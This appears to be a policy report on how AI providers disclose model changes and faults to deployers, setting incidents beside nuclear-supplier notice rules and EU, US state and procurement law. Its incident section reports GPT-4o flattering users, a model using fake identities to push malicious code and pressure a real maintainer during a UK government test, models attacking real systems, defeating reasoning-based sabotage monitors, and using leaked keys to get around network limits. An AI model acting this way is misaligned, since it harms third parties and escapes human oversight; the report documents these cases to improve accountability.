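On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

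OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on X on Sunday 27 April that recent updates had gone wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the company posted its first statement on its website late on 29 April. On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller account of how it trains and reviews updates and why its tests had missed the problem.

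A short notice on 24 April that the model's tone had changed would have been accurate, and it would have given people a reason to look more closely. OpenAI could not have warned users about sycophancy, because it had no test for it at that stage of its reviews. But some of its expert testers had noticed a change in tone, and some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI's explanation covers only ChatGPT, but the company also offered developers an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", meant to follow the version in ChatGPT. Deployers using that alias probably received the sycophantic model with no more warning than the public did, while those using a dated snapshot should have been unaffected.

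After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, whether "subtle" or not, and to list known limitations. In early September 2025, it wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a different model. Users then noticed their chats changing models before the company said the routing had begun, and an OpenAI executive explained it on X. OpenAI had told people roughly what would happen but not when, so its announcement would fail Abraham and Bucknall's test, which requires an effective date.

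xAI's Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on X, went wrong twice in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. On 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to its prompt, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI explained this the next day and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July, an update led the bot to post antisemitic replies over a period of about 16 hours. xAI published a full explanation on 12 July, four days after the episode, and said that the underlying model was not the cause. A deployer that called the model directly would have wanted to know that, since its own product presumably did not receive the faulty instructions.

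In all of these consumer cases, the people who saw the bad answers could complain directly to the company responsible. The nurses and patients who rely on Larkfield's tool cannot easily do so.

### Services sold to deployers

Anthropic sells its Claude models through its own API, and Amazon and Google sell them through their cloud platforms. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. The cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run the models, but the problem looked at first like ordinary variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

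The earliest bug began affecting Claude Sonnet 4 on 5 August and grew worse from 29 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in the first week of September and fixed this bug on 4 September. It described the problem in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), at 00:15 UTC on 9 September, 35 days after the bug began. The same notice covered a second bug, which had affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September. Three days after the notice, Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. The company published a technical post-mortem on 17 September.

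The notice of 9 September gave dates and named models, which is more than many release notes do. It did not describe what a degraded answer looked like or give deployers a way to identify the affected requests. It described the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected by the first bug only as "a small percentage". Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) put that share at 0.8% at the start and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If Larkfield had been using that model, it would have known which month's messages to recheck but not which of them were affected, and it might not have thought rechecking worthwhile until it saw the 16% figure.

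The status page listed Anthropic's apps, developer console, API and coding tool as affected but did not mention Amazon's or Google's platforms. The post-mortem reported that the first bug had also affected requests on both, though on a much smaller scale. A deployer that bought Claude through Amazon or Google could have read the status page carefully and wrongly concluded that it had nothing to check.

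When the status notice appeared, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic had previously reported another fault that summer, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, drew a similar wave of complaints in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced them to three changes. The changes did not affect its API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build their own agents, so this was partly a problem for deployers.

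In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It told users why in a dialog box in the product, which also gave them a command to switch back. This is the most prompt notice in the record.

Users still complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice in a dialog box at startup and made the setting more visible, but most people kept the new default. Some may have preferred the speed. Others may have dismissed the notice and later failed to connect it with the worse answers. A company that had built an unattended tool with the Agent SDK might never have seen the notice, because nobody would have been at the keyboard. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

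The second change introduced a bug. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to save users money when they resumed. The program was supposed to do this once per session but kept doing it at every turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

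On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the model's system prompt to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It published its explanation of all three changes on 23 April and reset subscribers' usage limits.

Anthropic blamed the third problem on the new instruction combined with other prompt changes. OpenAI had similarly concluded that several adjustments to GPT-4o, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy together. A provider required to give notice only of changes it judged individually significant could honestly have decided that none of these adjustments qualified.

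Anthropic now explains product decisions through a dedicated X account and in threads on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Both are public and useful to people who check them, but neither emails a warning to deployers that don't.

### A failure mode found by a government tester

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, came across a failure during a simulated hacking exercise. Unlike the earlier cases, this one did not follow a change to the model. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models acted against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that UK AISI counted. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

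A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had also misconfigured some runs, which made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its rules, but the model sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report on 4 August, it told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the model had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. The institute's notice to those affected was prompt and unusually thorough.

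UK AISI does not list organisations using Mythos 5 among those it notified, and telling them was more naturally Anthropic's job. Anthropic offered the model only by invitation, through a defensive security programme, Project Glasswing, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains. Members received it without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available sibling. UK AISI's reassurance that the public does not get models in the tested configuration was therefore less relevant to them than to anyone else. Anthropic may have warned them privately, without leaving a public record.

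Deployers did not get most of the practical detail until 23 October, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) appeared. In August, the institute could not yet say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues describe resuming the task from an edited summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator standing in for the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

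The first precaution most deployers would take is to tell the model what is off limits. The explicit instruction usually worked, but not reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that deployers would more often put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request than in a summary, so the figure may not apply to their deployments.

They also found that six of the seven models compared often went ahead with an attack in situations where the models had said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Two of the six came from OpenAI, so a notice from Anthropic to all its customers would not have warned deployers of the OpenAI models.

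The newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A notice about Mythos 5 could therefore name only a version that had done better in tests, whereas Ansys could name a corrected one.

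### When the first explanation was wrong

Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during its own security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It also said its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

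Anthropic changed its view six weeks later. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which it published on 9 September, concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated reasoning, and said it had done so because it wanted to disclose quickly.

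A deployer reading the July account might have checked only its network settings, but by September the revised account gave it reason to worry about the model's judgement too. The company also reported that some of its monitors, which look for sabotage by reading a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the incident as having no real stakes. A deployer that relied on a similar monitor would want to know this quickly.

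The July notice correctly described what had happened but gave the wrong cause. Anthropic corrected it openly, which is how an interim report under Part 21 is supposed to work. The error would be a poor reason for providers to wait until they are sure before notifying deployers.

The September post also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company notified everyone affected by any of the four incidents.

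### The delays beside the nuclear limits

The table lists the cases with the most reliable dates. The last column shows the number of days from the start of the problem, or the release of the change, to the first published explanation.

| Case | Began | Identified | First published explanation | Fixed or stopped | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | Rollback began 28 April | 5 |
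| First Claude Sonnet 4 bug | 5 August 2025 | By 4 September | 9 September | 4 September | 35 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Planned change | On release | Reversed 7 April | 0 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 23 April | 10 April | 28 |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 23 April | 20 April | 7 |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August | Runs stopped 28 July | 10 |
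| Early Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Not stated | At least 221 |

The first, third, fourth and fifth rows concern products that people use directly, though the Claude Code changes also reached companies building on the Agent SDK. Only the second row describes a fault in the main service that deployers buy. That case also had the longest delay of any outside the security tests, but one case is not enough to conclude that deployers generally wait longer than consumers.

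A nuclear supplier that has to leave the evaluation to its customers must notify them within five working days. UK AISI, a tester rather than a supplier, published exactly five working days after the alert. OpenAI published two days after it recognised the problem. Anthropic would have missed the limit in the case of the deleted reasoning, because it published nine working days after the fix and must have known the cause before the fix.

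The relay maker's first notice had to reach the NRC within 69 days of discovery. Every AI case except the Opus 4.6 incident became public in less time than that, even counting from the day the problem started.

This comparison makes the AI companies look somewhat better than they should. The nuclear figure is a legal maximum, and suppliers may take less time. Faults in a hosted model also tend to show up quickly because thousands of customers use it at once, whereas a badly soldered relay can go unnoticed in a cabinet for years. The harm from a model fault also builds up faster. A tool like Larkfield's sorts messages every day, so a 69-day wait would mean more than two months of unreliable results.

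For three of the faults in the table, the provider gave customers an explanation only after it had fixed the problem. The explanation came three days after the fix for the shorter answers, five days after for the Sonnet 4 bug and 13 days after for the deleted reasoning. By then, a deployer could recheck old work, but it was too late to switch to another model or put a person in charge while the fault was active.

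Most of the longer delays came before anyone had identified the fault. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. A deadline that ran from documented discovery, as in Part 21, might not have started for weeks, while customers wondered whether their own software was to blame. The company could have told customers much earlier, with little effort, that it was investigating reports of worse answers.

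### What the record leaves out

These cases are public because someone chose to publish them or because enough users complained. The table cannot include changes that a provider made quietly and no customer traced back to it, or faults that a provider explained only in private emails. The delays above are therefore not an industry average. The true figures are probably worse, because the delay never ends when a change or fault is never disclosed.

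The companies also supplied nearly all of the dates. UK AISI's test is the only case in which someone other than the provider found the fault and wrote the first report. Outside researchers can catch some of the other faults by testing models repeatedly, but they cannot establish when a provider knew about them.

Six of the seven rows concern Anthropic's models, which reflects how much the company publishes and which models UK AISI happened to test. The table therefore doesn't show that Claude breaks more often than its rivals, or that Google's and Meta's models, which don't appear in it, never got worse. Even Anthropic wrote in its 2025 post-mortem that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail", a remark Willison quotes in *Anthropic* while welcoming the disclosure.

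Anthropic missed the Opus 4.6 incident in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further case as serious. UK AISI has searched around 40,000 of its own old transcripts for similar behaviour. Both organisations were looking for dangerous actions in testing and training, so neither search measured how many ordinary faults customers never heard about.

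Providers have begun to set their own disclosure rules. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and six reports on models that had, among other things, used leaked access keys and got around network limits (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). Anthropic is setting up a regular process with criteria for what it reports and when. These measures should produce a fuller record of alarming behaviour, but they may do little for a deployer whose model has just become worse at its job. Each company will also still decide which of its cases meet the criteria.

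## Which AI laws and contracts already require notice

Several laws already require AI providers to report serious incidents or publish documents about their models, but most reports with a deadline go to a regulator. A company like Larkfield has to rely for notice on its contract and two articles of the EU's AI Act, one of which will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers to warn deployers of risks they discovered, but repealed it before it took effect.

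### Larkfield's position under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the company that developed the model is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, Larkfield is the provider of an *AI system* built on it, and the clinic is the deployer. A duty to inform deployers therefore helps the clinic but not Larkfield, which has to look for duties owed to "downstream providers".

The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems. Larkfield's tool would probably be one, either as a triage system for emergency patients, which Annex III lists, or as a medical device that needs outside certification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due on 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems,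 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If a new underlying model counted as a significant change, a provider could end Larkfield's exemption by pointing an alias at a new snapshot, without either company noticing.

### Documents for companies that build on a model

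Article 53 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, official online text) requires providers of general-purpose models to write documentation for companies that intend to build on them, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. These requirements have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

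The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the documents, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, number of parameters, input and output formats, and training data. It does not list known faults, test results or changes in behaviour. A provider whose testers had found the problem with long messages would struggle to argue that this was not a limitation, so it probably ought to add it to the documents. But it could do so by editing a web page, and Larkfield would find out only by checking that page again.

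The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, goes a little further. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) is meant to give downstream providers the information they need to integrate a model and meet their own obligations. Signatories agree to update the documentation when a model changes, keep old versions for ten years, and answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days in ordinary circumstances. But Larkfield won't know to ask unless it already suspects that something is wrong.

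*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) distinguishes between "pull" arrangements, where the customer asks for information, and "push" arrangements, where the supplier sends it unprompted. Push arrangements work better when the customer may not know there is anything to ask about, such as after the supplier updates its product. Article 53 and the Code rely mostly on pull arrangements.

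Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence do not have to provide even this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a *systemic risk*.

### The EU duty to disclose failure modes

Article 25 of the Act has the wording closest to that of a defect notice. A company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider, and the original provider must help it comply. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes", according to the European Commission's *Article 25*.

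Under Article 25, if a hospital bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to sort patients' messages, the provider would have to disclose that the chatbot overlooks symptoms after long lists of prescriptions. But the provider can avoid this duty with one line in its terms of use clearly stating that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25 also sets no deadline and leaves unclear whether the provider must pass on failure modes it discovers later.

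Larkfield's case is harder to classify because it buys access to a model, not a finished product. In Schnurr's interpretation, a model with guardrails and extra functions can already be a general-purpose AI system. If what it buys does not qualify, Larkfield has to rely on paragraph 4, which the amendments extended to mention AI models explicitly.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and assistance the supplier will give. The agreement must provide enough for the system to comply with the Act, but the companies settle the details. A large hospital group might insist on five days' notice of every new failure mode, while Larkfield would probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. In June 2026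 it was still drafting guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE.

The cloud platform between Larkfield and the model's developer complicates this further. Schnurr recommends that paragraph 4 bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk system's provider. The platform would then have to give Larkfield the information, after obtaining it from the developer under a separate contract. Article 25 mostly doesn't address that step. The recommendation is practical because Larkfield cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify. It would also suit large suppliers, and Microsoft was among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series.

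Under the amendments, a company that breaches either paragraph can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Notice to the clinic

The Act will protect the clinic better than it protects Larkfield. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, the provider of a high-risk system must take corrective action immediately if it has "reason to consider" that the system does not conform to the Act, and must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. A company with such reason could not avoid this duty as easily as GM and Boeing avoided their reporting deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

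At least one AI law will therefore require a direct warning to the organisation using a faulty system. That duty falls on Larkfield, which can pass on only what it knows. Article 20 does not require the model's provider to send Larkfield a similar warning.

### Incident reports to regulators

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

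Article 73's start date is confusing. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, and it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind before those rules apply. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, ahead of the original date (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

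If Larkfield's tool is a medical device, Article 73 will cover only incidents that breach fundamental rights law. A late diagnosis would fall under the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice gives its signatories between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Article 55 does not require providers to tell the companies that use their models.

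Schnurr notes that Article 73 creates no separate duty for suppliers to help with an investigation. He suggests that suppliers share information about serious incidents connected to their product, including incidents at other customers. Larkfield could then learn, for example, that the same model had missed symptoms in a hospital's triage software.

Two American states also require incident reporting by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers incidents such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury, but not a model's failure to notice a symptom.

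Larkfield could not read these reports anyway, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Larkfield could read the transparency report that SB 53 requires large developers to publish when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. That report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, is aimed at severe harm.

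### Colorado's 90-day notice

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered developers of systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. If a developer discovered that its system had caused or was likely to cause unlawful discrimination, it had to tell the state's attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days. A credible report from a deployer also started the 90-day period.

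Much of this is worth copying. One deployer's complaint could have led to a warning to all the others, which Part 21 does not guarantee. Limiting the duty to *known* deployers was also sensible, because a developer cannot notify customers it cannot identify, but it would have left out companies whose use of a cloud platform hid them from the developer.

The subject matter was limited to discrimination, so inaccuracy alone would not have qualified. A model that ranked messages in Spanish as less urgent would have. The problem with long messages is a borderline case, because patients with long lists of repeat prescriptions tend to be older, and a lawyer might have argued that the model discriminated by age.

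Nobody ever had to send such a notice, because Colorado replaced the 2024 Act before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The state first delayed the Act until 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

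Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists the 90-day duty among the broader requirements that Colorado's new law replaced. The new law still has disclosure and record-keeping rules for developers. They appear to cover a system's intended uses, limitations and risk mitigation, and may require notice of updates that affect these, though that last point needs to be checked against the statute.

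ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the repeal to criticism that the old obligations would stifle innovation. Besides notices, those obligations included a general duty of care, risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, so the repeal is poor evidence that the notices were unworkable, though there is also no evidence that they would have worked.

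### Federal purchasing

A government can require notice from its AI vendors by contract, without passing a law. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which encourages agencies to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features or components. Each agency still has to write this into its own contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, tried to go further. In March 2026 it proposed a standard clause that covered, among other things, how a supplier handles changes to its product ("change management"). The clause would have overridden the seller's commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

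GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have placed the duties on the "contractor," defined as the company in direct contract with the agency. A reseller could therefore have been responsible for changes that a model developer made without telling it. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* lists greater liability for third-party AI providers among the proposal's possible effects. Such a clause would give a company in Larkfield's position a strong reason to demand notice from its own supplier.

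Industry objected, and the GSA issued a substantially revised version in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision applies only to large language models, and its new title refers to safeguarding data within them. This suggests the GSA's focus had shifted from how models change to what happens to the government's information.

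Sellers were still responding to the proposed clause in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The GSA had planned to gather comments before issuing a formal proposed rule. As of early December 2026, no government-wide clause requiring notice of model changes appeared to be in force.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

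The Defense Department has treated a supplier's continuing power over its model as a security risk, and a federal appeals court has accepted that view. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

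The US government issued its risk designations of Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government then told the appeals court in Washington that this ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were distinct actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

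The statute before the appeals court, section 4713 of Title 41, concerns the risk that someone might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate how it works. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

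The case shows a limit of notice, although it was not about notice. Larkfield trusts its provider and wants to hear about mistakes and updates. A buyer that fears deliberate interference by its supplier would not feel much safer if that supplier promised to warn it first. It would want a copy of the model on its own computers or the right to approve each change. Either would slow down repairs, because a provider that can interfere with a hosted model can use the same access to fix a failure mode overnight.

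### What providers promise in their own policies

Larkfield's most immediate protection is whatever its suppliers promise all their customers. Those promises mostly concern retirement, when a provider withdraws a model altogether. Companies revise their policies often, so these notice periods, from 2025, need checking before anyone relies on them:

- **Anthropic** promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.
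- **Microsoft** promised customers of its Azure OpenAI service at least 60 days for generally available models and 30 days for previews.
- **Amazon** promised at least six months between marking a model on its Bedrock platform as "legacy" and withdrawing it.
- **Google** promised an email two weeks before pointing a "latest" alias for its Gemini models at a new version.

The time a deployer has to move to another model can depend more on the host's policy than on the developer's. A deployer using Claude through Amazon could have had three times as long as one buying directly from Anthropic.

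Google's promise is the most relevant to behaviour changes because it covers more than retirement. The email would give Larkfield two weeks to test the new version, but might not explain what it does differently.

None of these policies included a promise to tell customers about a newly discovered fault. Ansys's paid service for nuclear customers does include one. A deprecation page may not be part of the contract, in which case a deployer that received too little notice could have no remedy.

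### Who receives notice, and when

The law gives deployers like Larkfield more than incident-reporting rules alone do. Three of the EU duties in the table are owed to companies that build on someone else's AI, but none requires the provider to send a warning within a fixed time of finding a fault. Except in Colorado's repealed Act, every deadline in the table set in days or hours is for a report to a government.

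| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53, since August 2025 | Offering a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | None; the Code allows 14 days to answer requests | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 25(2), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one | That company | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
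| EU Article 25(4), same dates | Supplying a model for a high-risk system | The system's provider | Set by the contract | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 20, same dates | Reason to consider that a high-risk system breaks the Act | Distributors and deployers; also authorities if there is a risk | Immediate correction; no fixed period for notice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 55, since August 2025 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
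| EU Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National authority or AI Office | 15, 10 or 2 days | Set mainly by national law |
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | State government | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation for large developers |
| California SB 53, transparency reports | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public | By release | $1 million per violation |
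| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | State government | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Colorado's 2024 Act, repealed | Discovered discrimination risk | Attorney general and known deployers | 90 days | Never applied |
| Providers' policies, as of 2025 | Retirement or, at Google, a new version behind an alias | Customers | Two weeks to six months | Depends on the contract |

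## Fixing the version and specification that a change is measured against

eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions* defines a deviation under Part 21 as a departure from a written requirement, normally one in the purchase contract. The relay maker's contract named an alloy, so an engineer could check the batch against that requirement.

A company that builds on a general-purpose AI model often has neither a fixed version of the model nor a written requirement for it. The company may not know which version is answering its requests. Its contract probably doesn't state how well the model must do a particular job, because the provider sells the same model for drafting emails and checking invoices. A provider required to report deviations would then have nothing to measure them against.

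### A hospital group that uses an alias

Suppose a hospital group has built its own version of Larkfield's tool. It calls the provider's model directly, through an alias. The model flags urgent messages from patients, and nurses read those before the others.

The group receives 500 urgent messages a day. Before it started using the tool, it ran an acceptance test on old messages that its doctors had marked as urgent, and the tool flagged 95% of them. If the daily messages resemble the test messages, the tool misses 25 urgent messages a day. The group decided this was acceptable.

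That 95% applies to whichever snapshot the alias pointed to on the day of the test. Once the provider points the alias at a new snapshot, the hospital has a test result for a model it no longer uses. The provider has also never seen the figure. If the new snapshot flagged only 90%, missed messages would double to 50 a day without the provider breaking any promise.

### Names that move

DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases behind the alias "deepseek-chat". The first, in May 2024, raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 63.9% to 77.6%. The March 2025 upgrade raised its score on a mathematics competition from 39.6 to 59.4 and changed its writing style. Two upgrades came a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025, so a hospital running a two-week acceptance test could have finished on a different model from the one it started with.

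DeepSeek published a version name and a date for each of these upgrades, so they were not silent updates under Abraham and Bucknall's definition. The hospital could have learned that the model had changed, but not much about how the change affected urgent messages. The log mostly lists gains in coding, mathematics and reasoning, and a model can improve at all three while flagging fewer patients with chest pain.

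DeepSeek said it would discontinue the name "deepseek-chat" on 24 July 2026, but it has likewise changed the models behind newer names. On 31 July, it put a further-trained model behind "deepseek-v4-flash", a name that looks like a fixed version, and since 10 September it has temporarily sent requests for that name to V4.1 Flash.

Other providers are open about their aliases. Google Cloud's *Model versions* explains that an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and recommended that customers use specific versions in finished products. The hospital can protect itself most easily by following that advice.

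It has become harder to tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the alias "gpt-5" beside a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The *GPT-6 Astra* page, for OpenAI's newer flagship, gives only "gpt-6-astra". OpenAI labels this the default snapshot, but it is the only entry in a list of "snapshots and aliases". Anthropic also dropped dates from its model names, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, but its *Model IDs and versioning* states that each such name is a fixed snapshot and that any updated version gets a new name. A hospital should get that assurance in writing from any provider whose model names carry no date.

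### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how common these practices are. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducibility and whether outsiders can monitor the model. Four further questions apply to seven inference hosts. Some questions are worth more than one point, so a provider can score at most 37.

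Providers scored 16.4 points on average. OpenAI scored the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. Meta's score may be low partly because its API was open only as a preview or through a waiting list for parts of the study.

The totals are less useful than the individual answers, because they add together things as different as a retirement notice period and a machine-readable changelog. These are the answers that matter most for a reporting duty:

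| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Describes behaviour changes to existing versions | 3 or 4 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
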